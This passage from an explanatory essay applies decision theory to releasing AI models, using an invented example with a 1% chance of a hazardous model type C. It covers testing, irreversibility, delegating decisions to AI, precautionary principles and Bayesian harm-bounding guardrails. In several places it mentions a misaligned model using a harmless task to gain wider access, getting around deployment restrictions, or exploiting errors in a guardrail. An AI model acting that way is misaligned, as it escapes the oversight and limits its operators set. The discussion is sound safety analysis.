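Full release beats refusal when c is below about 0.08%, but it beats restricted deployment only when c is below about 0.04%. Having a safer way to get some of the benefit therefore raises the standard for full release. Restricted deployment is best when c is between about 0.04% and 1.8%, and refusal is best above that.

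At 1%, C is about 25 times too likely for full release. A single test with no false alarms would have to detect C about 96% of the time for a negative result to bring that probability below 0.04%. The company's existing assessment detects C 10% of the time.

### When another test is worth its cost

A test is worth running only if some result would change the choice. Its value is the expected value of choosing after seeing the result, minus the expected value of choosing now.

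The company's original assessment met this condition, but only just. Before the assessment, restricted deployment had an expected value of 0.115. A pass raised it to 0.16, while a fail would have lowered it to −0.29 and led the company to refuse. Since a pass had a probability of 0.9, the assessment was worth

0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.115 = 0.029.

All of this value came from the possibility that the policy would fail the test. A pass made the company more confident, but it would have chosen restricted deployment anyway.

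Now that the model has passed, the company could run another test. The table shows the most payoff it should give up to do so, in the example's units.

| Next test | Value |
|---|---|
| The same assessment, independent of the first | 0.013 |
| The same assessment, if type C is certain to pass again | 0 |
| A new test that detects C 90% of the time, with 5% false alarms under A and B | 0.16 |
| A test that always detects C and never gives a false alarm | 0.59 |
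| Complete knowledge of which hypothesis is true | 0.79 |

The value is zero, even though the model could still fail, because the company would choose restricted deployment whatever the result. If type C always passes, a failure rules C out. Restricted deployment would then have an expected value of about +0.10, despite the higher probability of B.

Testing also takes time. Suppose the model will be useful for a year and its payoffs accrue evenly, so that each month of delay loses a twelfth of the total payoff. If repeating the assessment takes a month, the expected value falls from 0.160 to 0.159, even if the results are independent. The new test for C would be worth a delay of up to about six months. The company could avoid the delay by keeping the model in restricted use during the test, but that use might cause some harm.

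### Harm that cannot be undone

So far the calculation treats a release as a single event, but a company may learn more later. That knowledge is more useful if the company can still change its decision. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year developed this idea for decisions such as whether to build on wild land.

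Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version with two periods. The owner of a tract of land can develop it now or preserve it and decide again later, by which time the future benefits of each choice will be known. Development is permanent. An owner who preserves the land can pick the better use once the facts are in, so the expected benefit in the second period is

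E[max(develop, preserve)],

where E stands for the expected value and max for the larger of the two. If nothing new could be learned, the owner would have to pick one use on present beliefs, and the expected benefit would be

max(E[develop], E[preserve]).

The first quantity is never smaller than the second, because choosing separately in each case is at least as good as making one choice for all of them. The difference is the option value of waiting. Fisher stresses that this value doesn't depend on risk aversion. Waiting has this value only if new information arrives and the decision-maker can still act on it.

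To apply this to the example, suppose the model's year is divided into two halves, with each payoff split equally between them. Suppose also that the company may discover at mid-year which hypothesis is true. If it does, it can choose again, unless its first choice was irreversible.

| Choice for the first half | Company learns whether or not it uses the model | Company learns only through use |
|---|---|---|
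| Wait | 0.475 | 0.08 |
| Restricted deployment, with the ability to withdraw | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Restricted deployment, without the ability to withdraw | 0.445 | 0.445 |
| Full release, with the ability to withdraw | −4.15 | −4.15 |
| Full release, without the ability to withdraw | −9.25 | −9.25 |

If the company will learn whether the policy is hazardous even without deploying it, waiting is better than a restricted deployment that the company can't withdraw, but worse than one it can. If the company can learn this only by using the policy, waiting loses most of its value.

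Much of the economic debate about delaying AI depends on where learning comes from. As Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value*, Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive whether or not land was developed. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make a similar assumption about AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to go back. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the less likely one becomes. They find that adoption should start slowly and speed up as confidence grows. This holds even for a planner who is not risk-averse, because sectors that wait can still avoid the harm.

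Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms by using the technology. Waiting then teaches nothing, and it can make sense to accept an expected loss at first in order to learn. Suppose use brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below b/d. If full use reveals any harm and society can then stop, the threshold rises to

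(1 + δ)b/(d + δb),

where δ is the weight given to the second period, between 0 and 1. (The working paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff from which Gans derives the result gives a plus.)

In the example, b = 1 and d = 1,001, since the net loss is 1,000. Learning through use could therefore raise the threshold for full release from about 0.1% to at most 0.2%, still far below C's 1%. Gans mainly considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, for which d may be only a few times b and the argument is stronger. He also finds that society has a reason to hold back when adoption is irreversible, though a limited start may still be worthwhile for what society learns from it.

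*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how businesses adopt AI, similarly separates piloting from both deploying and waiting. A pilot costs a limited amount, and the firm learns something from it that it wouldn't learn by waiting. But a trial run preserves a real option only if the firm has a credible right to choose again and a limit on its losses. In the invented example, the company must be able to withdraw the model and contain what it does in the meantime.

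### What waiting costs

Refusal can also have permanent effects. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost–benefit analysis that both the costs of a policy and the harms it is meant to prevent may be irreversible. If a model would have helped to develop a drug sooner, a later release won't help patients who have already died. Given the company's present beliefs, refusal gives up an expected benefit of 0.95 from full release to avoid an expected loss of 10.2, and both belong in the same calculation.

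Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the costs of delay much further. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

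(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

This uses the same formula as the release threshold, b/(b + L). The benefit is 1,360 extra years and the loss is 40, so the threshold is 1,360/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom's 97% differs from the 0.1% in the example only because the payoffs differ.

Bostrom counts only effects on people who already exist, so extinction counts as a loss of at most their remaining years. He leaves future generations for later work and cites an earlier paper of his in which very long delays could be justified if they reduced the risk of extinction. Even for people alive today, maximising average life expectancy can be a poor guide. It favours a launch with a 96% risk of killing everyone, because people would live so long in the other 4% of cases. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationism he sees in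 Bostrom's newer paper abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom's analysis of timing is the part that applies best to ordinary releases. In his model, where risk falls as safety research continues, the longest worthwhile delays occur when safety progress is moderate. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. The exception is when the risk starts extremely high and barely falls, in which case the best choice is never to launch. For many values of these inputs, he recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Delaying a single company's model also forgoes much less benefit than delaying a cure for ageing, and even less if similar models are already available.

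### Handing decisions to a model

Releasing a model usually means letting it make decisions for people. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when it is rational for a person (the principal) to delegate decisions to an AI (the agent) without being sure how well aligned it is. The principal is uncertain about the agent's beliefs, values and reach (the range of actions and situations open to it).

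They begin with an agent that shares the principal's values and differs only in its beliefs. When should the principal let it make every decision, whatever the options and payoffs? Their Theorem 3.2, which comes from Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, gives the answer: exactly when the principal totally trusts the agent. Total trust means that for any quantity X and any number t,

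E[X, given that the agent's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t,

where E is the principal's own expectation. For example, if the principal learned that the agent expected a project to earn at least $5 million, she would have to expect at least $5 million too.

This doesn't require the agent to be certain or even accurate about its own reliability. Suppose either a or b is true, and the principal thinks them equally likely. She must bet on one, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong, so her expected payoff is 0 if she chooses herself. The agent would be 80% confident in a if a were true and 90% confident in b if b were true, so it would bet correctly either way, and delegating guarantees a payoff of 1. But in an example from Dorst and colleagues, the supposed expert is 80% confident in whichever answer is false, so delegating guarantees a loss.

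Theorem 3.4 allows the agent to have different values as well. It is rational for the principal to delegate every kind of decision if and only if the agent shares every preference between actions that she would have after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. With that knowledge, she must also be at least as confident of one event as of another whenever the agent considers the first more probable. Herrmann and colleagues describe this as near-perfect alignment.

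For any disagreement between the principal and the agent, the proof constructs a decision in which it matters. If the principal, knowing the agent's beliefs and values, would prefer action a but the agent would prefer b, the decision is between two plans. One plan leads to a and the other to b if the agent has those beliefs and values, and both lead to the same result otherwise. The agent picks the plan the principal likes less, so she would do better to choose for herself. The theorem assumes that all such combined plans are available, that the agent knows its own beliefs and values, that it might choose either way when indifferent, and that at least one guaranteed outcome is better than another.

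However, hardly anyone delegates every decision. Dorst and colleagues point out that a person may defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Herrmann and colleagues show that delegating only some decisions requires less agreement between principal and agent. In their example, a principal who thinks the chance of rain is 50% will be offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she does not yet know. The agent will estimate the chance at either 60% or 40%. She believes the agent is underconfident, so that rain is certain if its estimate is 60% and impossible if its estimate is 40%. If the price is between 0.4 and 0.6, she expects the agent to choose correctly every time. At any other price, it will make the same choice she would have made by herself. She should therefore delegate, even though she would sometimes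 disagree with the agent if she knew its estimate. At a price of 0.9 and an estimate of 60%, for instance, she would want to buy and the agent would not.

Greater reach can also make up for misalignment. In another example, Alice can choose whether to open each of three boxes containing gains or losses, while Bob can also open two others that contain only gains. With the same beliefs and values, Alice would average 0.67 per box and Bob would average 1.9. She should still delegate to Bob if he kept some of the money, as long as he took less than about 1.2 per box. But greater reach can make things worse if it gives the agent access to more damaging options.

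Other examples show how narrow the trade-off can be. One gives Bob extra information about a box but distorts his payoffs at random. Herrmann and colleagues' list of outcomes gives Alice an average of 1.92 if she delegates and 2 if she decides herself. Another example is meant to show that she should pay a cautious adviser $50, but under the listed outcomes she loses about $2 on average if she delegates and breaks even if she doesn't. The general result doesn't depend on this example, since the boxes with better prizes already prove that delegating to a misaligned agent can be worthwhile.

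The release threshold gives a rough test for whether to give a model a task. In the invented example, the model has a 5% probability of being hazardous, so the task is worthwhile if the possible loss is less than 19 times the benefit. Drafting text that a person will check may meet this standard even if running a power station does not. The calculation assumes that the damage stays within the task, but a model of type C might use a harmless-looking task to gain access to something more valuable. It also assigns the same loss to all hazardous models, although real models may be misaligned to different degrees, which Fudenberg and Liang leave to future work.

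### Do people and models maximise expected utility?

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both the principal and the agent maximise expected utility, but acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice. Evidence about language models is mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a scale of utilities to their answers. These scales predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. But the researchers also report a gap between such utilities and the models' behaviour.

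A good fit to one set of choices may also fail to extend to new ones. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 statements about possible outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. Against the same alternative, a model with coherent preferences should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one. The table shows the share of comparisons in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models kept all seven versions in order.

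| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering improved coherence, but the largest model was less coherent than the mid-sized one. The measure counts even one small dip across seven versions as a failure, so these models may still have fairly stable preferences. Incoherence could make a model less likely to pursue a harmful aim persistently, as under hypothesis C, but it would also make its behavior in new situations harder to predict.

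Someone can maximise expected utility correctly and still delegate too much to an AI because their beliefs about it are wrong. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports laboratory evidence that people expect an AI to choose as humans do, or as they would themselves. It then uses a model of delegation to show how these mistaken expectations distort decisions about when to rely on AI.

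Herrmann and colleagues defend their assumption in two ways. First, expected utility is a standard for how people ought to decide, even if they fall short of it. Second, they argue that if delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment when the agent is rational and easy to understand, it will be no easier with an opaque neural network. This second defence supports their warning about universal delegation more than their case for limited delegation, which needs a reliable estimate of how the agent will perform on particular tasks. A track record can provide that estimate without any theory of the agent's utilities. Their simulations suggest that a principal can learn when to delegate by trial and error, though they add that this method becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. The invented company can also calculate expected values by assigning probabilities and payoffs to what the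 model might do, whether or not the model maximises anything.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Suppose a critic adds hypothesis D, under which any use of the model leads to a loss of a trillion. The critic admits D is far-fetched and gives it a probability of one in a billion. D still subtracts 1,000 from the expected value of both full release and restricted deployment, so the company must refuse. No realistic amount of testing would make D unlikely enough to ignore. The critic could raise the same objection to any other model, so whoever can imagine the worst outcome seems to have the most control over decisions based on expected value.

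This can happen without an invented hypothesis, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, which assumes that the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's power. As the technology's growth rate approaches the rate at which society discounts the future, the best level of adoption at any given time falls to zero, however small the initial probability of disaster. This is because the future benefits become so large that a delay hardly reduces them, while the damage from a disaster would be enormous.

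One response is that refusing to release a model could also lead to a remote catastrophe. The rejected model might have prevented a pandemic, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could reduce other threats to human survival. If we can imagine a one-in-a-billion chance that release causes a loss of a trillion, we can imagine the same for refusal. This weakens the critic's case for refusing, but there is no reason to think that the two possibilities exactly cancel. If they don't, the choice depends on the difference between two guesses that no one can check.

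Another response is to limit the loss assigned to any outcome. If no loss can exceed a million, D subtracts at most 0.001 and no longer determines the decision. Some economic models include such a limit, and Acemoglu and Lensman cite work by Charles Jones in which the decision to use an AI that might cause extinction depends crucially on whether utility is bounded. But someone has to choose the limit, and the company could ignore D if the limit were a million but not if it were a trillion.

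The company could instead ignore all probabilities below some cutoff, but small risks add up. If 100 developers each ignored an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%.

None of these responses removes C from the calculation, because a probability of 1% isn't tiny. Engineers routinely guard against far less likely failures. The more serious difficulty is that the 1% began as a judgement and the assessment didn't change it, so people who start with different judgements may never agree.

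The company can still make its decision depend less on the worst case by choosing options that limit the possible loss. If full release would lose a million under C instead of 1,000, restricted deployment would still have an expected value of +0.16, as long as its own loss under C stayed at 20. If that loss rose above 36, refusal would be better. The company therefore needs good evidence that its restrictions would hold against a model trying to get around them.

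## What if the probabilities themselves are in dispute?

The company in the invented example favoured restricted deployment because it gave hypothesis C a probability of 1%. Suppose it consults several experts, whose estimates for C run from 0.1% to 3%, and finds no fault in any of their arguments. Restricted deployment beats refusal only if the probability of C is below about 1.8%, so their estimates support different decisions.

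### Unknown odds and missing hypotheses

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. In one version, the first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on a draw from the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this preference, because anyone who thinks red is unlikely should be glad to bet on black. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion. A gambler would be even worse off with a third urn that might contain something other than red and black balls.

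The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses "risk" for cases where decision-makers know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them, "uncertainty" for cases where they know the outcomes but have only rough probabilities or none, and "ignorance" for cases where their list of outcomes is incomplete. A developer with thousands of representative trials is close to facing risk, in this sense, for common errors. The company faces uncertainty about C, and ignorance if none of A, B and C is the true account of its model.

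Expected utility theory gives every event exactly one probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to the theory. This approach represents a belief by a set of probabilities, which in the example would be every value of C from 0.1% to 3%. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, calls a probability imprecise if no single number accurately characterises it, and says reflection can't make up for a lack of information. More discussion among the experts therefore might not narrow the range.

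### Choosing from a range

B stays at 4% as C varies, and A makes up the rest. The table gives the expected value of each option at the two ends of the range. Each option's expected value changes linearly between them, so its best and worst cases are at the ends.

| | C at 0.1% | C at 3% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | −0.24 | −29.27 | 29.27 |
| Restricted deployment | +0.34 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
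| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |

Full release is worse than both restriction and refusal throughout the range, so the company can rule it out without settling the dispute.

The simplest method is to average the experts' probabilities and maximise expected value as before. Two experts at the ends of the range average 1.55%, which makes restricted deployment worth +0.05. If a third expert also says 3%, the average rises to 2.03% and the value falls to −0.05. The geometric average of the first two is about 0.55%, which gives a value of +0.25. The decision therefore depends on which experts the company consults and how it combines their answers.

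Maximin over a set of probabilities selects the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Restricted deployment could be worth as little as −0.25 and refusal is always worth 0, so maximin selects refusal. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from conditions on preferences in 1989. Its weakness is that it considers only the worst case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option is worth 7 or 6 and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because 6 is more than 5, even if the better scenario has a 99% chance.

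Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best one available at the same probability. If the probability of C is 0.1%, refusing falls short by 0.34. If it is 3%, restricted deployment falls short by 0.25. Minimax regret selects restricted deployment because its largest shortfall is the smallest of any option.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted mixture of the worst and best cases. With weight w on the worst case, restricted deployment scores

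w × (−0.25) + (1 − w) × 0.34.

This is positive if w is below about 0.58. A company refuses if it gives the worst case more weight than that, and setting w to 1 turns the rule into maximin. Hurwicz's rule makes the degree of pessimism explicit, but someone still has to choose w.

In their original forms, maximin and minimax regret use no probabilities and compare only the payoffs under each hypothesis. Both would lead to refusal here, because restricted deployment could lose 20 under C, while refusal gives up at most 1 under A. They would lead to refusal even if the model had passed a thousand excellent tests, since test results affect only the probabilities. Treating a range of probabilities as complete ignorance therefore discards evidence.

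Other rules can leave more than one option open. Under maximality, the company may take any option unless a single alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. E-admissibility allows an option only if it is best for at least one probability in the range. Here, both rules allow either restriction or refusal. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives a small numerical example in which such rules differ.

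Maximality and E-admissibility also differ if the company can run a pilot with half the gains and losses of restricted deployment and a set-up cost of 0.01. Restriction is better than the pilot when C is below 1.8%, and refusal is better when C is above it. E-admissibility therefore rules out the pilot, because it is never the best option. Maximality allows it, because neither restriction nor refusal beats it throughout the range. Minimax regret would choose the pilot, because its regret never exceeds 0.18, a lower maximum than any other option has.

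An option that the company doesn't take can also change its choice between the others. Suppose that instead of the pilot, it could spend the year searching older models for signs of type C, with an expected value of −0.1 if C is at 0.1% and +0.2 if C is at 3%. The largest regret is then 0.45 for restriction, 0.44 for the search and 0.34 for refusal. Under minimax regret, the company would now choose refusal, though it would have chosen restriction before the search was available. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that robust choice inherently depends on context and may legitimately break the usual rules of consistency. The company may still find this change hard to explain to outsiders.

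Maximin and minimax regret give different answers in the example even though the probabilities and payoffs are the same. Maximin depends only on the possible losses from restriction, while minimax regret also depends on the benefits that refusal might give up. More evidence about the model can't settle how much a missed benefit should count, but it can make the question irrelevant, because the two rules give different answers only when the range includes values both above and below 1.8%.

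The test from the previous section detects C 90% of the time and has a 5% false alarm rate. If it found nothing, the top of the range would fall from 3% to about 0.3%. Restricted deployment would then be worth at least +0.30 whichever expert was right, and both rules would select it. If the test raised an alarm, restricted deployment would be worth between roughly 0 and −6.9, and both rules would reject it. A good test can therefore settle the decision even while the experts still disagree about the probability by a factor of 20 or more.

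Philosophers dispute whether unknown odds are a reason for caution. *Can Imprecise Probabilities Be Practically Motivated?* challenges the idea that ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, is desirable. It describes this idea as the main practical reason for using imprecise probabilities in decisions. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that ambiguity aversion is a weaker foundation for precaution than risk-avoidance, which gives more weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are exact. On that view, the company might have reason to refuse even if every expert agreed that C was exactly 1%.

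A comment on the LessWrong question *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* argues that when someone admits to much ignorance, and so uses wide ranges of probabilities, maximality permits nearly every option and maximin makes them all look catastrophic. The company therefore needs a reason to leave some probabilities and theories out of the set.

### The most alarming theory that is still plausible

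In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members have different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions of harm works if the majority agrees with that member, but it can fail if that member is outnumbered. The highest prediction can never be lower than the correct one. Since some theories are more plausible than others, the paper uses Bayes' rule to decide which ones to leave out.

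The planned guardrail is a program that checks each action an AI proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm is too high. A theory here is a probabilistic account of what generates the observations, and it also gives a probability of harm for each action. If the observations are independent and come from the same source, the true theory's probability tends towards 1 as they accumulate. After enough data, the theory with the largest product of current probability and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true one. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

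An AI that acts on the world affects what it observes next, so its observations are not independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues consider the inverse of the true theory's probability, 1/P, and show that it doesn't increase on average. The assessment in the example illustrates why. If B is true, 1/P(B) starts at 1/0.09, or 11.1. A model of type B passes with probability 0.4, which raises the inverse to 1/0.04, or 25. It fails with probability 0.6, which lowers the inverse to 1/0.54, or about 1.85. The average is

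0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 1.85 = 11.1.

A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. So if B is true, there is at most a 5% chance that its probability will ever fall to a twentieth of 9%, or 0.45%, however many tests the company runs. More generally, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its prior. This is their Proposition 4.2, and they construct a case showing that the limit can't be improved in general. The proposition assumes that each theory's predictions about the tests are calculated correctly.

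The bound on harm follows in one step. Let h be the true probability of harm from a proposed action and p₀ the true theory's prior. For each theory i, let pᵢ be its current probability and hᵢ the probability of harm that it predicts. Proposition 4.3 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

h ≤ (the largest value of pᵢ × hᵢ) / (δ × p₀).

This holds because the true theory is one of the candidates and its current probability is at least δ × p₀. But dividing by such a small number can make the bound useless. Suppose the true theory had a prior of 0.01, the allowed error δ is 5%, and the largest product comes from a theory with a current probability of 0.01 and a predicted harm of 0.1. The bound is then

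(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.01) = 2.

This bound is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. For the bound to fall to 1%, a theory that predicts harm with probability 0.1 would need a current probability of at most 1 in 20,000.

Propositions 4.4 and 4.5 avoid dividing by a small number by using a shortlist of theories. With the theories ranked from most to least probable, the shortlist includes each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ × p₀, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays on the shortlist. The true probability of harm is then no higher than the highest probability predicted by any theory on the shortlist. This is like maximin with the least plausible theories removed.

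With a prior of 0.01 and an allowed error of 5%, α has to be below 0.0005. After the pass, A, B and C would all remain on the company's list, so the bound would be the harm C predicts. Setting α at 0.02 would drop C, but if C were true, the guarantee would no longer hold. The calculation also requires p₀, which nobody knows because nobody knows which theory is true. The company can replace p₀ with the lowest prior it believes the true theory could have had, but the experts might disagree about that too.

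Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated bandit, a decision problem named after slot machines. An AI repeatedly chooses among 10 actions, each with a random set of up to 10 features. An action's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and each reward includes random noise. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes, which counts as harm and ends the episode. The setup imitates a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail at several thresholds for blocking an action.

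A guardrail that knew the true theory almost eliminated explosions at sufficiently low thresholds. At a threshold of 10% it had many, since 25 actions with a 10% chance of harm each would lead to an explosion in 93% of episodes. A guardrail that averaged over the theories had no explosions at low thresholds and frequent ones at higher thresholds. The behaviour of the guardrail based on Proposition 4.5 depended strongly on α:

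- With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent.
- With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so both explosions and rewards were low.
- In between, it performed much like averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward.

The guarantee applies only when α is very small, at the cautious end of its range. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so an allowed error of 5% requires α to be below about 0.00005. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger. The experiment therefore supports the mathematics but doesn't show that the cautious rule is more useful than averaging. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the unsolved problems, along with the difficulty of calculating the probabilities for a realistic set of theories and the possibility that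 an AI will learn to exploit errors in the guardrail.

Bengio has since worked on Scientist AI, a design meant to predict events without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the design, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for its central component, the Predictor. The Predictor would be trained to approximate Bayesian probabilities for statements in ordinary language, and never rewarded for the consequences of its answers. A guardrail would withhold an answer if the Predictor estimated that releasing it would raise the probability of harm too much. That estimate averages over possible explanations, whereas the 2024 bound uses the plausible explanation that gives harm the highest probability.

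The 2026 theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training will produce a dangerous Predictor. It groups possible Predictors by how well they meet the training objective. If r is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and training can multiply that share by at most k, this probability is at most k × r. For example, if r is one in a million and k is 100, it is at most 1 in 10,000. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that dangerous Predictors are rare because harm would require many coordinated errors, and that training has no direct reason to favour them. These arguments are plausible, but they aren't measurements of r or k in a working system.

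The theorem also measures safety against the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data. It doesn't show that those data are enough to recognise the relevant dangers, and it doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes. Even a perfectly honest Predictor could therefore approve a dangerous action if its data contained no sign of the danger.

### When the truth is not on the list

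The 2024 bound assumes that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a theory with a prior of zero stays at zero. The other probabilities still add up to 1, so you can't tell from the total that the true theory is missing.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. Suppose the coin is fair, but an observer considers only two theories, that it lands heads 70% of the time or that it lands heads 30% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. After 400 tosses, the counts of heads and tails will probably differ by at least 10, which gives odds of at least about 4,800 to 1 in favour of a false theory. As the tosses continue, the observer will eventually become just as confident in the other false theory, and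 will keep switching between the two forever.

The company could make a similar mistake. Its list omits the possibility that the model is well-meaning but prone to errors. If that is true and the model fails a test, the failure will be counted as evidence for B. A longer list would help, but only with hypotheses that somebody has thought of. It would also give each hypothesis a smaller share of the prior on average, which makes the bound on harm more cautious.

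Another approach is to reserve some probability for "none of the above", much as Anthropic's risk reports allow for risks outside the pathways they list. The probabilities of the named hypotheses then add up to less than 1, but Bayes' rule can't update the reserve properly because nobody can say how likely a pass would be under an unspecified hypothesis. Suppose the company had reserved 2% before its assessment. A pass would raise the reserve to 2.2% if the unknown hypothesis made passing certain, and lower it to zero if the hypothesis made passing impossible.

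The payoff is also unknown, but the company can calculate how bad it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose that after the pass it reserves 2% and keeps the other three hypotheses in their existing proportions, so that restricted deployment is worth 0.16 if one of them is true. Restriction still beats refusal if

0.98 × 0.16 + 0.02 × x > 0, or x > −7.8,

where x is its average payoff under the unknown hypotheses. The company can't test a hypothesis that nobody has described, but a strict cap on spending or access to computer systems may limit the damage whatever the reason for the model's behaviour.

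### The precautionary principle

Governments faced similar problems in regulating chemicals and pollution long before they considered AI. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regulators often disregarded possible harms because scientists hadn't yet proved a causal link, as with asbestos and lung disease. In response, the 1992 Rio Declaration said that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The 1998 Wingspread statement went further, calling for precautions even before scientists had fully established the causes and placing the burden of proof on whoever wanted to carry out the activity.

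Such statements leave open how likely and how serious a threat has to be. The philosopher Daniel Steel's more precise account has a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. Filling in all three produces one version of the principle, according to a review of his 2015 book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A version for AI might be that if there is credible evidence (the knowledge condition) that a model could cause a catastrophe (the harm condition), it should be released only with limits that would contain the damage (the precaution).

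Stephen Gardiner proposed another precise form in 2006, based on conditions suggested by the political philosopher John Rawls. He recommends maximin only if four conditions hold:

1. The decision-makers have no probabilities for the outcomes, or only very unreliable ones.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
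4. Those outcomes are realistic.

These conditions exclude most ordinary choices, including the one between 7 or 6 and 15 or 5 if the stakes are small.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. Such a principle requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence. But regulation brings risks of its own, so the principle forbids that too. For example, refusing to release a model because it might lead to a disaster may delay a medical treatment. Sunstein argues that weaker versions avoid this problem only by being trivial, since everyone already accepts that we can act without absolute proof.

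Defenders reply that few people propose the principle Sunstein attacks. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Steel also requires consistency, meaning that a version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also condemn it. His efficiency requirement then favours the less costly precautions among those that pass this test. If the company's harm condition were "any loss of life", it might rule out refusal, because delaying the treatment could lead to deaths. A condition that covers only disasters on the scale of C's loss of 1,000 would rule out full release but allow refusal, unless refusal could credibly lead to a comparable disaster.

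Steel answers the charge of triviality by interpreting the weak version as a limit on which decision rules people may use. A rule that can't recommend any precaution without exact probabilities would be ruled out, because it would turn uncertainty into a reason for inaction. The history of asbestos suggests that this limit isn't trivial, since regulators did use a lack of proof as a reason to wait. A developer would violate this limit by arguing that the company may ignore hypothesis C because nobody has proved it.

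Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that any serious version of the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions for rational choice. A rule that gives absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe, for example, would reject any benefit, however large, if it came with the smallest increase in the probability of catastrophe. This violates the condition that some gamble between a better and a worse outcome is always acceptable in place of a middling one. Defenders replied that Peterson assumes people can rank all outcomes and at least compare their likelihoods, which they can't do when they need the principle. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* weakens this reply by extending his results to cases where people can't do this. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) criticizes Gardiner's version specifically, and argues that a collection of practices from navigation matches our intuitions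 about precaution better than his single rule does.

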